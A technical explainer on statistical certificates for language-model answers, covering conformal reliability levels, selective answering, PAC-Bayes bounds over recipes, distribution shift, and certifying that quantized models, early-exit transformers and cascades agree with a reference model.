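Many users want a single answer instead of a set. Mouzouni's reliability level is the number of calibration questions on which the most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. Computing it only requires judging whether each top answer is acceptable, while building larger sets requires finding how far down the list an acceptable answer appears.

The table gives the published levels in percent. All five models date from the first half of 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

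| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 96.0 | 89.8 | 95.4 | 93.8 |
| MMLU | 83.4 | 81.6 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 77.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 96.8 | – | – | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| Film recommendations | 75.4 | – | – | – | – |
| HumanEval | 69.9 | – | – | – | – |

Mouzouni says that the level falls with capability within each model family, but GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. The gap is seven of 500 questions, which could easily be chance.

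The figures for TruthfulQA and for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, measure something different from the others. On these two benchmarks, Mouzouni first labelled every response correct or incorrect, using GPT-4.1 as a judge for TruthfulQA and running tests for HumanEval, and then took a vote among the labels. The 96.8% is the share of questions on which "correct" won the vote. The correct responses to a question may have differed from each other, and a user without the labels could not take this vote.

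Taking more samples per question raises the level only slightly. Voting over 20 answers instead of using a single one reduced GPT-4.1's error rate from 6.4% to 4.6% on GSM8K and from 21.2% to 20.0% on MMLU. By the margin law, voting cannot fix errors on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

### What 90 correct votes out of 100 establish

If the majority vote is right on 90 of 100 checked questions, the reliability level is 90/101, or 89.1%. A standard one-sided 95% binomial lower bound on the accuracy is only 83.6%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different quantities.

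The reliability level is below the true accuracy on average, but a user with only one calibration set can't assume this of its level. If the vote is right on 90% of all such questions, calibration sets of 100 contain 90 correct votes on average, so the average level is 89.1%. However, 45% of these sets contain at least 91 correct votes, which gives a level above 90%. The conformal theorem requires the target to be fixed before the data come in, and here the data determine the target, so the theorem doesn't support Mouzouni's description of the level as a lower bound on coverage.

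The binomial bound addresses that user's situation. If 90 of 100 votes are correct, the lower bound on accuracy is 83.6%, because a true accuracy of 83.6% would produce 90 or more correct votes only 5% of the time, and a lower accuracy would do so even less often. Whatever the true accuracy is, at most 5% of calibration sets give a bound above it. This calculation requires independently drawn questions, not just exchangeable ones.

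The gap between the level and the lower bound shrinks as the user checks more questions. With 45 correct out of 50, the level is 88% and the lower bound is 80%. GPT-4.1's level of 94.6% on GSM8K corresponds to 474 correct out of 500, which gives a lower bound of about 93%. The 50 to 100 checks in Mouzouni's method are enough for a rough estimate, but too few to show with 95% confidence that a model with 90% accuracy is well above 80%.

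### Answering only when agreement is high

A user who can accept some unanswered questions may get a much lower error rate on the rest. In selective answering, the system returns the majority answer if the share of sampled answers that agree with it reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

Suppose the user sets the threshold at 0.8 before seeing any results and checks 200 questions. The system answers 120 of them and gets six wrong, an observed error rate of 5%. Applying the same calculation as before to the 120 accepted questions gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 9.6%. This calculation assumes nothing about how well agreement tracks correctness. If agreement were useless, the accepted answers would have a high error rate, which the checks would probably reveal.

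If the user instead tries ten thresholds on the same 200 questions and keeps the one with the lowest bound, the chance that this bound is too low can exceed 5%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and choosing the lowest favours a threshold that was lucky in this sample. Allowing each bound only a 0.5% chance of being too low fixes this, because the ten chances then add up to at most 5%. The bound for six errors in 120 rises from 9.6% to 12.5%, and it remains valid whichever threshold the user picks.

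Another remedy is to fix an error target, say 10%, and test the thresholds in order from strictest to loosest. The user stops at the first threshold whose ordinary 95% upper bound on the error rate exceeds the target, and uses the last one that passed. The chosen threshold can have a true error rate above 10% only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The method therefore needs no further correction for testing several thresholds, but one unlucky result at a strict threshold ends the search.

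### Conformal aggregation of reasoning paths

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the threshold for weighted votes. The method samples 16 solutions per question and gives each a quality score q, for example from a reward model (a model trained to rate responses). Each solution's vote has a weight of e^q. The system returns the answer with the largest total weight if that answer's share of the weight exceeds the threshold, and otherwise abstains.

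They limit the confident-error rate, which is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. With 200 checked questions and a limit of 10%, they choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers given + 1) / 201 ≤ 0.10

This allows 19 wrong answers, compared with 20 without the correction. The extra 1 counts the new question as an error in advance, and the proof depends on it. Suppose someone knew the right answers to all 201 questions and chose the lowest threshold with at most 20 errors among them. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 201, so it would be an error with probability at most 20/201. The user's actual threshold is at least as strict, and a stricter threshold can turn answers into abstentions but cannot add errors.

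This correction is much smaller than the one for ten thresholds because the guarantee is weaker. Like the reliability level, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. It also limits errors as a share of all questions, so the error rate among accepted answers can be much higher. With Qwen3-1.7B on HotpotQA and a 10% limit, the system answered 25% of the questions. Its wrong answers amounted to about 8% of all questions, which is within the limit, but 32% of the answers it gave.

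The next table shows the effect of a 5% limit, averaged over 20 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets. MATH-Hard contains the hardest problems in the MATH competition set. The figures in brackets are the shares of questions answered.

| Benchmark and model | Majority vote, no abstention | Majority vote, calibrated | Weighted vote, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 90.1% (39%) | 90.2% (45%) |
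| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.3% | 92.4% (58%) | 92.3% (63%) |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.3% | 94.2% (65%) | 94.9% (80%) |
| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 88.0% | 93.4% (73%) | 93.5% (77%) |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 89.2% | 95.5% (87%) | 94.6% (86%) |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from abstention. Weighting mainly lets the system answer more questions, partly because 16 equal votes allow only 16 levels of agreement, so the threshold often has to be much stricter than the error limit requires. With four solutions per question and a 5% limit, the DeepSeek model answered 34% of the GSM8K questions with equal votes and 62% with weighted ones.

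Some of the errors in the Qwen3 rows occurred because the program that reads the answers sometimes included in the answer a tag that marks the end of the model's reasoning. Removing the tag raised Qwen3-14B's majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 89.0% to 95.3%.

Abstention improves accuracy only if correct answers pass the threshold more often than wrong ones. Suppose the vote is right on 80% of questions, and 90% of correct answers pass but only 30% of wrong answers do. Accuracy among accepted answers is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or 92%. If both pass equally often, accuracy stays at 80%. Gu and colleagues estimated these pass rates from the calibration set to predict the accuracy at each threshold, and the predictions closely matched the results on test questions.

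A threshold on agreement cannot filter out wrong answers that are unanimous. For Qwen3-14B, the grader rejected a unanimous answer on 35 of 1,300 MATH questions, so a calibration set of 200 contains about five of them. A 2% error limit allows only three errors, and the system abstained on every question in 90% of the random divisions. At least 24 of the 35 answers were correct, but the grader required an exact match and rejected equivalent forms such as −1/4 for −0.25. A grader that rejects correct answers can therefore make a certificate unnecessarily strict, and one that accepts wrong answers would make it too lenient.

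Very small calibration sets cannot support strict limits. Even with no errors, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most α, so a 10% limit needs at least nine questions, a 5% limit at least 19, and a 1% limit at least 99.

### Abstaining and deferring in code generation

The same method can decide when to accept a generated program. The system samples several programs per task, groups them by their outputs, and accepts a program from the largest group if that group's share meets a threshold. Otherwise it abstains or defers the task to a programmer. To calibrate the threshold for a 5% limit, the user could take 200 tasks with tests and choose the lowest threshold at which at most nine accepted programs fail, since (9 + 1)/201 is just under 5%.

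Generated programs have to be checked by running the tests. In Mouzouni's experiment on HumanEval, about 65% of GPT-4.1's single programs passed the tests, but GPT-4.1 approved 91.5% of all the single programs when it judged them by reading the code. A threshold calibrated on those judgments would have missed most of the failures. On 26.8% of the tasks, none of 20 programs passed, so the only way to avoid an error was to abstain.

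The certificate limits how often the system accepts a program that would fail tests like those used for calibration. An accepted program can pass its tests and still be wrong. If this happens on 2% of tasks and the certificate's limit is 5%, the limit on accepting wrong programs is 7%.

When a system defers to a second model instead of abstaining, the second model's errors also count. Suppose the first model's accepted programs are wrong on 5% of all tasks, and the system sends 40% of tasks to a second model that fails on 30% of those. The second model adds errors on 12% of all tasks, for a total of 17%. To certify the whole system, the user has to check its final output, whichever model wrote it. The proof for abstention no longer applies, because a stricter threshold may send a task that the first model solved to a second model that gets it wrong. The user can instead choose a few thresholds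 in advance and calculate a corrected bound for each, as in the example with ten thresholds.

### Choosing the whole procedure after seeing the results

In practice, users don't only adjust a threshold. They also compare prompts, temperatures, numbers of samples and stopping rules on the same checked questions, and may keep checking until the results look good. Li and Long published a certificate in November 2026 that covers all of these choices. They call each complete procedure a recipe.

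A simulation shows why choosing the best of many recipes requires a correction. It used 128 recipes that were each wrong half the time and tested each on 256 questions. The recipe with the lowest observed error rate appeared to be wrong only 41.9% of the time, on average across runs. For that recipe, an ordinary single-recipe upper bound with a nominal 5% failure rate fell below the true 50% in 61% of runs.

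The same problem occurred with real answers. Li and Long drew 3,000 random calibration sets of 150 GSM8K questions for each of four lists of recipes. They compared an ordinary 95% bound on the best recipe's error rate with that recipe's error rate on the remaining questions. The bound was too low in 8 to 9% of cases when they chose among four or five sample counts and in about 22% when they chose among 25 or 27 recipes, while their own certificate was never too low.

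The certificate is a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Before seeing the calibration data, the user lists M recipes. Let L̂ be a recipe's error rate on n checked questions and L its true error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every recipe and every n at once:

kl(L̂ ‖ L) ≤ [log M + log(2√n · n(n + 1)/δ)] / n

Here kl measures the distance between two error rates:

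kl(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The certified error rate is the largest L that satisfies the inequality.

For one recipe and a fixed n, the average of exp(n · kl(L̂ ‖ L)) over calibration sets is at most 2√n. The exponential therefore exceeds 2√n/δ′ with probability at most δ′. The proof sets δ′ = δ / (M · n(n + 1)) for each combination of recipe and n. These values sum to δ over all M recipes and all values of n, so the user can choose the recipe and the stopping point after seeing the results.

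In the main GSM8K test, Li and Long compared votes of one, three, five and nine samples from GPT-4.1 mini on 659 checked problems. Five samples did best, with 26 errors, or 3.9%. With M = 4 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 21.3 and the certified error rate is 10.9%. On the other 660 problems, the error rate was 3.9%. The certificate is valid but almost three times the observed error.

Choosing among four recipes contributes 1.4 of the 21.3, and the 5% failure rate contributes 3.0. The remaining 16.9 comes mostly from letting the user stop at any time. A similar bound for a sample size fixed in advance gives 0.066. Li and Long found that an existing method, which combines a separate anytime-valid bound for each recipe, was tighter in all four of their full-scale tests.

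| Model and benchmark | Checked problems | Votes chosen | Held-out error | PAC-Bayes bound | Combined anytime-valid bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, GSM8K | 659 | 5 | 3.9% | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 659 | 17 | 7.3% | 14.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MATH-500 | 250 | 5 | 29.6% | 47.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 250 | 9 | 26.8% | 49.1% | 38.2% |

For a short list of recipes, the combined bounds are therefore the better choice. The PAC-Bayes form is more flexible. The user can give more weight in advance to recipes expected to do well, which reduces their penalty by replacing log M with log(1/weight). It also covers systems that choose at random among several recipes. In a test with 27 recipes, three tied for the fewest errors. Choosing among these three with equal probability replaced log 27 with log(27/3), which lowered the bound from 0.198 to 0.193.

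Li and Long prove that any certificate that stays valid after picking the best of M recipes must include a term of order log M in the worst case. The number of checked questions is a more practical obstacle. With four recipes, a user needs 571 checked questions to bring the bound within twice the true error rate if that rate is 10%, and 4,076 if it is 2%.

The list and the weights must not depend on the calibration questions, even if the user has not seen the right answers. Suppose the right answer to every question is 0. Someone who has seen only the calibration questions could write a recipe that outputs 0 on those questions and 1 on all others. It would make no errors in calibration and be wrong on every other question. A user who thinks of a new prompt halfway through therefore has to test it on fresh questions.

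The same theorem can bound the average number of tokens used, if each recipe has a known maximum. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a rule that stops sampling when one answer leads by three votes, or after nine samples, had the same held-out error as a vote over a fixed 17 samples. Its certified error was slightly higher (15.4% compared with 14.5%), but its certified average token use was 1,755 instead of 5,458.

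To test whether the chosen recipe is better than another, Li and Long compare the two on the same questions, because a certificate for the chosen recipe alone doesn't show this. They could show that nine votes beat one for Qwen on GSM8K after 935 questions, whereas separate certificates for the two recipes would have needed about 21,000 questions to stop overlapping.

### When the questions or the model change

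All of these guarantees require new questions to resemble the checked ones. To test what happens when they don't, Gu and colleagues calibrated on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and tested on competition problems (MATH), and vice versa. The table shows the share of all questions answered wrongly when the limit on that share was 10%, before and after recalibrating on 25 checked questions of the new type. Brackets show the share of questions answered after recalibration.

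| Model | GSM8K to MATH | Recalibrated | MATH to GSM8K | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% | 5.4% (62%) | 14.0% | 8.5% (68%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.1% | 8.4% (41%) | 2.1% | 6.6% (86%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40.9% | 6.1% (19%) | 0.1% | 6.4% (91%) |

Moving to harder questions raised the error rate of two models to between two and four times the limit. Moving to easier ones made the same models too cautious, and Gemma answered only 9% of the GSM8K questions before recalibration. Qwen3-1.7B is about equally accurate on both sets but still exceeded the limit in one direction, because its wrong answers on GSM8K passed the threshold more often. Showing that two sets of questions are equally difficult therefore doesn't guarantee that the error rate will stay within the limit.

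If the mix of question types changes but the model's accuracy on each type does not, the user can correct the accuracy estimate by reweighting the calibration results. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. A calibration set with 80% easy questions gives an estimate of 90%, but if only half of the new questions are easy, the model's accuracy on them is 82.5%. Counting each easy calibration question 0.625 times and each hard one 2.5 times corrects the estimate. The user must know the new proportions to calculate these weights.

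A better confidence score can reduce errors when the test questions differ from the calibration questions, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang and colleagues combine answer frequency with a measure of how much the question affects the model's predictions at each internal layer. They calibrated on one academic subject of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested on another. On average, their answer sets missed the right answer on 11.9% of questions, compared with 14.4% for an earlier conformal method, and contained 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. The method needs access to the model's internal computations, which commercial services usually don't provide.

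A model update can break exchangeability even if the questions stay the same, because the calibration scores come from the old model. In Mouzouni's results on GSM8K, 90% coverage required one answer per question with GPT-4.1 but two with the newer GPT-5 mini, which ran without extended reasoning. A user who switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mini and kept the old threshold would have returned too few answers. Changing the temperature or the prompt can cause the same problem. To recalibrate, the user can run the new version on the stored calibration questions, which takes no new human work if a program can compare its answers with the key.

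Users can also monitor for changes while the system is running. Comparing agreement on old and new questions doesn't require checking any answers and can reveal some changes, but it can't reveal new systematic errors that leave agreement as high as before. To detect those errors, the user has to check a random sample of new answers. If the error rate is still 10%, the chance of finding ten or more errors in 50 answers is 2.5%, so finding ten is a good reason to recalibrate. Finding fewer offers limited reassurance, because a system whose error rate has risen to 15% would still have a 79% chance of producing nine or fewer.

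To check continuously, the user can bet against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%, using the same kind of running score as in the anytime-valid certificates. With a stake of 2, each wrong answer multiplies the score by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and each right answer multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If every new answer still has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the score reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, however long the user keeps checking. If the error rate has risen to 30%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 20 checks.

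## Certifying that a small model decides as a reference model does

A company that sorts its documents with a large, expensive model may be satisfied with that model's decisions and want a cheaper system that reproduces them. It then needs a certificate that the cheaper system agrees with the large model, rather than a certificate of correctness. The large model serves as the reference model, and its answers replace the checked answers in the calibration set.

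Let F(x) be the reference model's final decision on an input x, and let G(x) be the cheaper system's. Decision consistency is the probability P(G(X) = F(X)) that the two decisions agree on an input X drawn at random from some source.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Two models that are each 90% accurate on the same set of yes-or-no questions make identical decisions if they get the same questions wrong, but disagree on 20% of the set if they have no errors in common. Comparing their accuracy therefore doesn't show how often they agree.

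Decision consistency limits how far accuracy can fall. If the reference model is right on 90% of questions and the cheaper system disagrees with it on at most 5%, the cheaper system is right on at least 85%. In the worst case, every disagreement replaces a right answer with a wrong one. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) similarly bounds a system's total error by the reference model's error plus the loss from replacing it. The paper argues that a method meant to save computation should aim for fidelity to the reference model, since it does not try to improve on that model.

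### Answers that flip when a model is compressed

Developers often shrink a model by quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits, and then check that its accuracy has not dropped. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that this check misses many changed decisions. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

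*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Memory | Accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 14.8 GB | 77.3% | – |
| 8-bit | 8.3 GB | 77.1% | 1.1% |
| 4-bit, mixed precision | 5.2 GB | 77.1% | 2.7% |
| 4-bit, uniform | 4.9 GB | 77.2% | 4.1% |
| 2-bit, mixed precision | 3.6 GB | 74.6% | 10.7% |

The uniform 4-bit version is slightly more accurate than the 8-bit one but has almost four times as many flips.

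Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's lead, the gap in probability between its chosen option and the next most probable one. For Llama-2 70B on MMLU, the lead averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small leads are easier to overturn, so one 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. Each question had four options, and somewhat more than a third of the changed wrong answers became right.

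Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by 43%. *HiFA4* (2026) counts every changed prediction, so its "prediction flip rate" equals 1 minus decision consistency.

Newer models show the same effect. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested reward models, which pick the better of two responses. Quantizing one of them to 4 bits reversed 3.99% of its decisions but changed its accuracy by only 0.03 points.

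A small model mostly disagrees with its reference model on questions where the reference model is unsure. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a decision model called Clef-flash gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. These questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the disagreements between the original and each of four compressed versions. But one 4-bit version disagreed with the original on 11 of the 18,125 questions where the original was at least 90% confident. Confidence helps predict where two models will disagree, but bounding how often they do requires comparing them on a random sample of inputs.

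### A certificate from 59 questions

Suppose a user draws 59 questions at random, runs both models on each and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate were 5%, the chance of this result would be

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.85%

and for any higher rate it would be smaller still. The user can therefore state with 95% confidence that the models disagree on less than 5% of questions from that source. With only 58 questions, the chance would be 5.1%, just too high.

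The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the disagreement rate being certified. Certifying a rate below 1% takes 299 questions with no disagreements, and a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. Allowing a few disagreements requires a larger sample. For the 5% rate, for example, it takes 93 questions with at most one disagreement or 124 with at most two. These numbers come from the same binomial bound that gave a lower limit on accuracy from 90 correct votes out of 100.

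The user has to choose the plan beforehand. Someone who starts with 59 questions, finds one disagreement and then extends the sample to 93 has two chances to pass. If the true disagreement rate is 5%, the chance of a false certificate rises from 4.85% to 7.5%.

The 59-question test also often rejects good models. A model that disagrees with the reference on only 1% of questions passes 55% of the time. If the cheaper model disagrees too often, no test will certify it as a full replacement, but the user can still let it handle the questions on which agreement is likely and leave the rest to the reference model.

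### Confident Adaptive Transformers

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*, gave an early and exact guarantee for such a system. The cheap system is the first part of the reference model itself. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes its input through a series of layers, and on easy inputs the early layers may already contain enough information for the final decision. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the system must satisfy

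P(G(X) = F(X)) ≥ 1 − ε

In their main experiments, Schuster and colleagues used Albert-xlarge, a 24-layer model that sorts texts into categories, as the reference model. They left it unchanged and added a small early predictor after each of the first 23 layers to guess the category from that layer's output.

They then trained a second small classifier for each of these layers to predict whether the early answer matches the final one. Its inputs include the layer's internal state, the current and earlier predictions, and the gap between the two most probable categories. An early predictor's confidence is a less suitable signal because it estimates whether the answer is correct. If the final layer is wrong, a correct early answer does not match it.

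At run time, the system stops at the first layer whose consistency score exceeds a threshold. If no layer passes, it uses the final answer.

To set the threshold, the researchers run all 24 layers on each calibration question and record the highest consistency score among the layers whose early answers differ from the final one. If layers 3 and 7 give different answers from the final layer, with scores of 0.4 and 0.8, the recorded score is 0.8. A threshold of at least 0.8 would have prevented the system from stopping at either layer.

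With 99 recorded scores and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. By the ranking argument of conformal prediction, a new question's highest inconsistent score is at most this threshold with probability at least 95%. The system therefore has at most a 5% chance of stopping on an answer that differs from the reference model's.

None of these steps requires knowing the correct category. The calibration questions can be unlabelled because the guarantee compares G(x) with F(x), and running the full model gives F(x). They must be separate from the questions used to train the added classifiers, and exchangeable with the new questions.

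The table shows the results for a consistency target of 95%, averaged over 25 random splits of the data.

| Task | Measured consistency | Average layers used | Accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 97.2% | 10.8 of 24 | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Fact checking (VitaminC) | 96.9% | 16.8 of 24 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 97.1% | 10.2 of 24 | 92.5% | 94.4% |

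Consistency exceeds the target partly because the method records no score for questions where every layer agrees with the final layer. The 5% limit on disagreement therefore applies only to the other questions. If those are 60% of the total, disagreement over all questions is at most 3%.

At a target of 90%, a simple implementation cut the running time by 45% on film reviews and 49% on news topics, but only by 13% on fact checking. The added classifiers take time too, which matters most when the system rarely stops early.

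The guarantee holds however poor the consistency score is, and a good score only makes the system faster. With random scores, the system still met the 95% target on film reviews, but it used an average of 21.6 layers.

Schuster and colleagues also state that accuracy is at least (1 − ε) times the full model's accuracy. For a 90% accurate model and ε = 0.05, that gives 85.5%. The guarantee supports only 85%, because all the disagreements could fall on questions the full model gets right.

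### Later guarantees for early exits

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, extended guarantees for early exits to image recognition, image generation and other tasks. They distinguish two risks. The consistency risk is the loss when the full model's output is treated as the right answer. For ordinary classification, this is the disagreement rate. The performance-gap risk is the loss in accuracy relative to the full model, and measuring it requires correct labels. If two models are each 90% accurate but disagree on 20% of questions, the performance gap is zero and the consistency risk is 20%.

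Guarantees of agreement with a reference model come in two strengths, as do those based on checked answers. Control in expectation holds on average over calibration sets, while control with high probability holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of them, as with the 59 questions.

Their proposed rule for control in expectation picks the lowest threshold whose observed risk, after a small correction, is within the limit. It assumes that later layers perform at least as well as earlier ones on average, but this assumption is not enough to guarantee that control. Suppose 20 early layers each disagree with the final layer on 11% of questions, but on different ones, and each threshold selects a different layer. With 100 calibration questions and a 10% limit, at least one early layer will almost always have a low enough observed risk by chance. The rule then selects a layer with a true risk of 11%.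 Their high-probability rule avoids this problem by accepting a threshold only if all stricter ones also pass.

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) applies the high-probability guarantee to models that can either answer directly or write out long reasoning first. The system answers some questions directly and uses full reasoning on the rest, and the paper bounds its loss relative to always using full reasoning. The tolerance for this loss matters only if it is smaller than the loss from never using full reasoning, since otherwise the user could skip the reasoning altogether.

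In the later *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) adjust the exit threshold at run time to try to maximize the chance of a correct answer, rather than consistency with the final layer. They point out that early answers can't improve on the final layer if they are judged by whether they agree with it. Since the correct answers are unknown at run time, their method relies on a trained estimate of reliability, and its results depend on how accurate that estimate remains on new data.

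### Cascades of two models

A cascade answers with a small model if that model's confidence reaches a calibrated threshold, and with a reference model otherwise. Database researchers use cascades to search large collections for documents that meet a condition, such as court opinions that reverse a lower court's ruling. They call the small model the proxy and the reference model the oracle. "Accuracy" in their papers usually means agreement with the oracle, which may itself be wrong.

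Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, introduced a method called BARGAIN. For a fixed collection of documents, a target T and a failure probability δ, it guarantees

P(share of decisions that match the oracle ≥ T) ≥ 1 − δ

Here the randomness comes from which documents the method samples. Unlike the 59-question certificate, this guarantee covers one existing collection rather than future inputs.

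BARGAIN starts with a strict threshold and samples documents on which the small model's confidence exceeds that threshold. It runs the reference model on each one and bets that the two models agree on more than a share T of such documents. With T = 0.9 and a stake of 1, each agreement multiplies the score by about 1.1 and each disagreement by about 0.1. If δ = 0.1, the score must reach 10, which takes 25 agreements in a row. BARGAIN then tries the next lower threshold. It stops when a threshold looks too difficult to certify and uses the last one that passed.

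The fixed order lets each test use the full δ, as with thresholds for selective answering. The bets also use the low variation in the results when the models nearly always agree, whereas Hoeffding's inequality does not account for it.

The table shows the share of calls to the reference model that each method avoided. The reference model was GPT-4o and the cheap model was GPT-4o mini, with T = 0.9 and δ = 0.1. SUPG is an earlier method that Zeighami and colleagues adapted for this comparison. The basic method uses random sampling and Hoeffding's inequality.

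| Method | Game reviews | Court opinions | Screenplays | Wikipedia discussions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPG | 3.2% | 24.4% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Basic method | 0% | 0% | 6.8% | 0% |
| BARGAIN, one threshold | 41.8% | 48.0% | 0% | 48.1% |
| BARGAIN, one threshold per answer | 36.7% | 58.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |

These collections have only 855 to 1,000 documents, so calibration calls use up much of the possible saving. On four larger collections processed by older kinds of models, BARGAIN avoided 65% to almost 100% of the calls. In three of those, however, at most about 2% of the items met the condition, so a model that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reference at least about 98% of the time.

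SUPG relies on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the sample size approaches infinity. Zeighami and colleagues built a difficult test by relabelling 100 images as meeting the condition. The task was to find at least 90% of all images meeting the condition, with at most a 10% chance of failure. In the worst cases, SUPG missed the target in more than 75% of runs, while a version of BARGAIN met it throughout.

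### Four cascade systems compared

In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared BARGAIN with three other systems on ten collections containing 254,369 documents in total. The reference model was Qwen 3.6 27B, and three of the systems used Qwen 3.5 9B as the small model. The fourth, ScaleDoc, trains a very small network for each search. The target was 95% agreement with the reference model, and the failure probability was set at 5%. Hou and colleagues ran each system 100 times per collection, except Task Cascade, which they ran once because it took up to 40 hours per search.

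| System | Basis for the guarantee | Runs that met the target | Average agreement | Reference calls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARGAIN | Proof for finite samples | 988 of 1,000 | 98.6% | 49.4% |
| LOTUS | Normal approximation | 982 of 1,000 | 97.1% | 83.3% |
| ScaleDoc | Proof for a different target | 850 of 1,000 | 96.0% | 50.7% |
| Task Cascade | None | 8 of 10 | 95.5% | 79.1% |

On average, LOTUS met the target in more than 95% of runs and avoided far more calls than BARGAIN, but on a collection of legal contracts it met the target in only 87 of 100 runs. Hou and colleagues point to the long documents and the difficult judgments they require. The 10% calibration sample also contained only about 49 of the collection's 489 documents, and a normal approximation can be poor for samples that small. BARGAIN met the target in at least 97 runs on every collection, but on the contracts it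 avoided just 11% of the calls, compared with 82% for LOTUS.

Hou and colleagues used the full set of reference answers to calculate the largest saving each system's confidence scores could have allowed. The figures for BARGAIN and LOTUS differed by less than two percentage points on every collection, so BARGAIN's caution does not come from a worse small model. One likely reason for the gap in actual savings is that the tested version of BARGAIN had to use equally strict thresholds for "yes" and "no". It also requires 95% agreement on the documents that the small model decides, although the other documents match the reference automatically. If the small model decides half the documents, 90% agreement on those is enough for 95% overall.

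Much of ScaleDoc's unreliability also comes from how it sets its threshold. When Hou and colleagues kept ScaleDoc's small networks but used LOTUS's calibration method, the share of runs that met the target rose from 85% to 96%, with about the same savings. With BARGAIN's calibration, the share rose to 99%, but the system avoided only 21% of the calls.

The share of calls that each system's scores would have allowed it to skip also depended on the reference model's confidence. For every system, this share was above 95% on the documents where the reference model was most confident and below 35% on those where it was least confident. This fits the finding that compression mostly flips uncertain decisions.

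Avoiding calls to the reference model does not always save money. The reference model costs $0.29 per million input tokens and the cheap one $0.08, so running the cheap model on every document costs 28% as much as running the reference model on the same text. The cascade therefore has to avoid more than 28% of the reference calls to save on input costs. BARGAIN avoided a smaller share than that on the contracts and on a set of screenplays. Task Cascade, which uses another model to design simpler preliminary questions, cost between 2.9 and 12.3 times as much as sending every document to the reference model.

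A cascade can also meet a high agreement target while performing poorly on a rare answer. In a collection of Enron emails, the reference model marked about 10% as coming from senior employees. A cascade could miss half of these and still agree with the reference on 95% of the emails. A user who cares about the rare cases should set a target for recall, the share of those cases that the cascade finds, which BARGAIN supports.

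### What invalidates the certificate

**Choosing the system after seeing the results.** Suppose a developer tests ten compressed versions of a model on the same 59 questions, and each version disagrees with the reference on 5% of questions, independently of the others. The chance that at least one version passes by matching the reference on all 59 questions is 39%. The developer can either test the chosen version on 59 new questions or require each version to match the reference on all of 104 questions, which limits each version's chance of passing wrongly to 0.5%.

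Choosing a threshold causes the same problem. Schuster and colleagues also tried choosing the fastest threshold that just met the target on one set of questions. On new questions, consistency fell below the target in six of twelve cases, by at most about 0.3 points. The shortfalls were small because the sets were large, but meeting the target on one set did not guarantee meeting it on new questions. *CascadeFilter* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the models and scoring rules before calibration and choosing only a pair of thresholds. Its tests remain valid for that choice.

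Hou and colleagues note that a certificate for a collection of documents does not cover that collection once more documents are added. If a cascade agrees with the reference model on 95% of 10,000 documents and someone adds 2,000 on which it agrees only 70% of the time, overall agreement falls to 90.8%. Hou and colleagues suggest monitoring the small model's scores, which requires no calls to the reference model, and recalibrating when the scores shift. Agreement can change even when the scores do not, so the user still has to compare some new decisions with the reference model's.

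The mix of inputs matters even without new documents. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a guarantee on average loss does not limit the loss within a particular group of inputs. If 5% of a company's documents are in Welsh, a cascade could disagree with the reference on all of them and still be 95% consistent overall.

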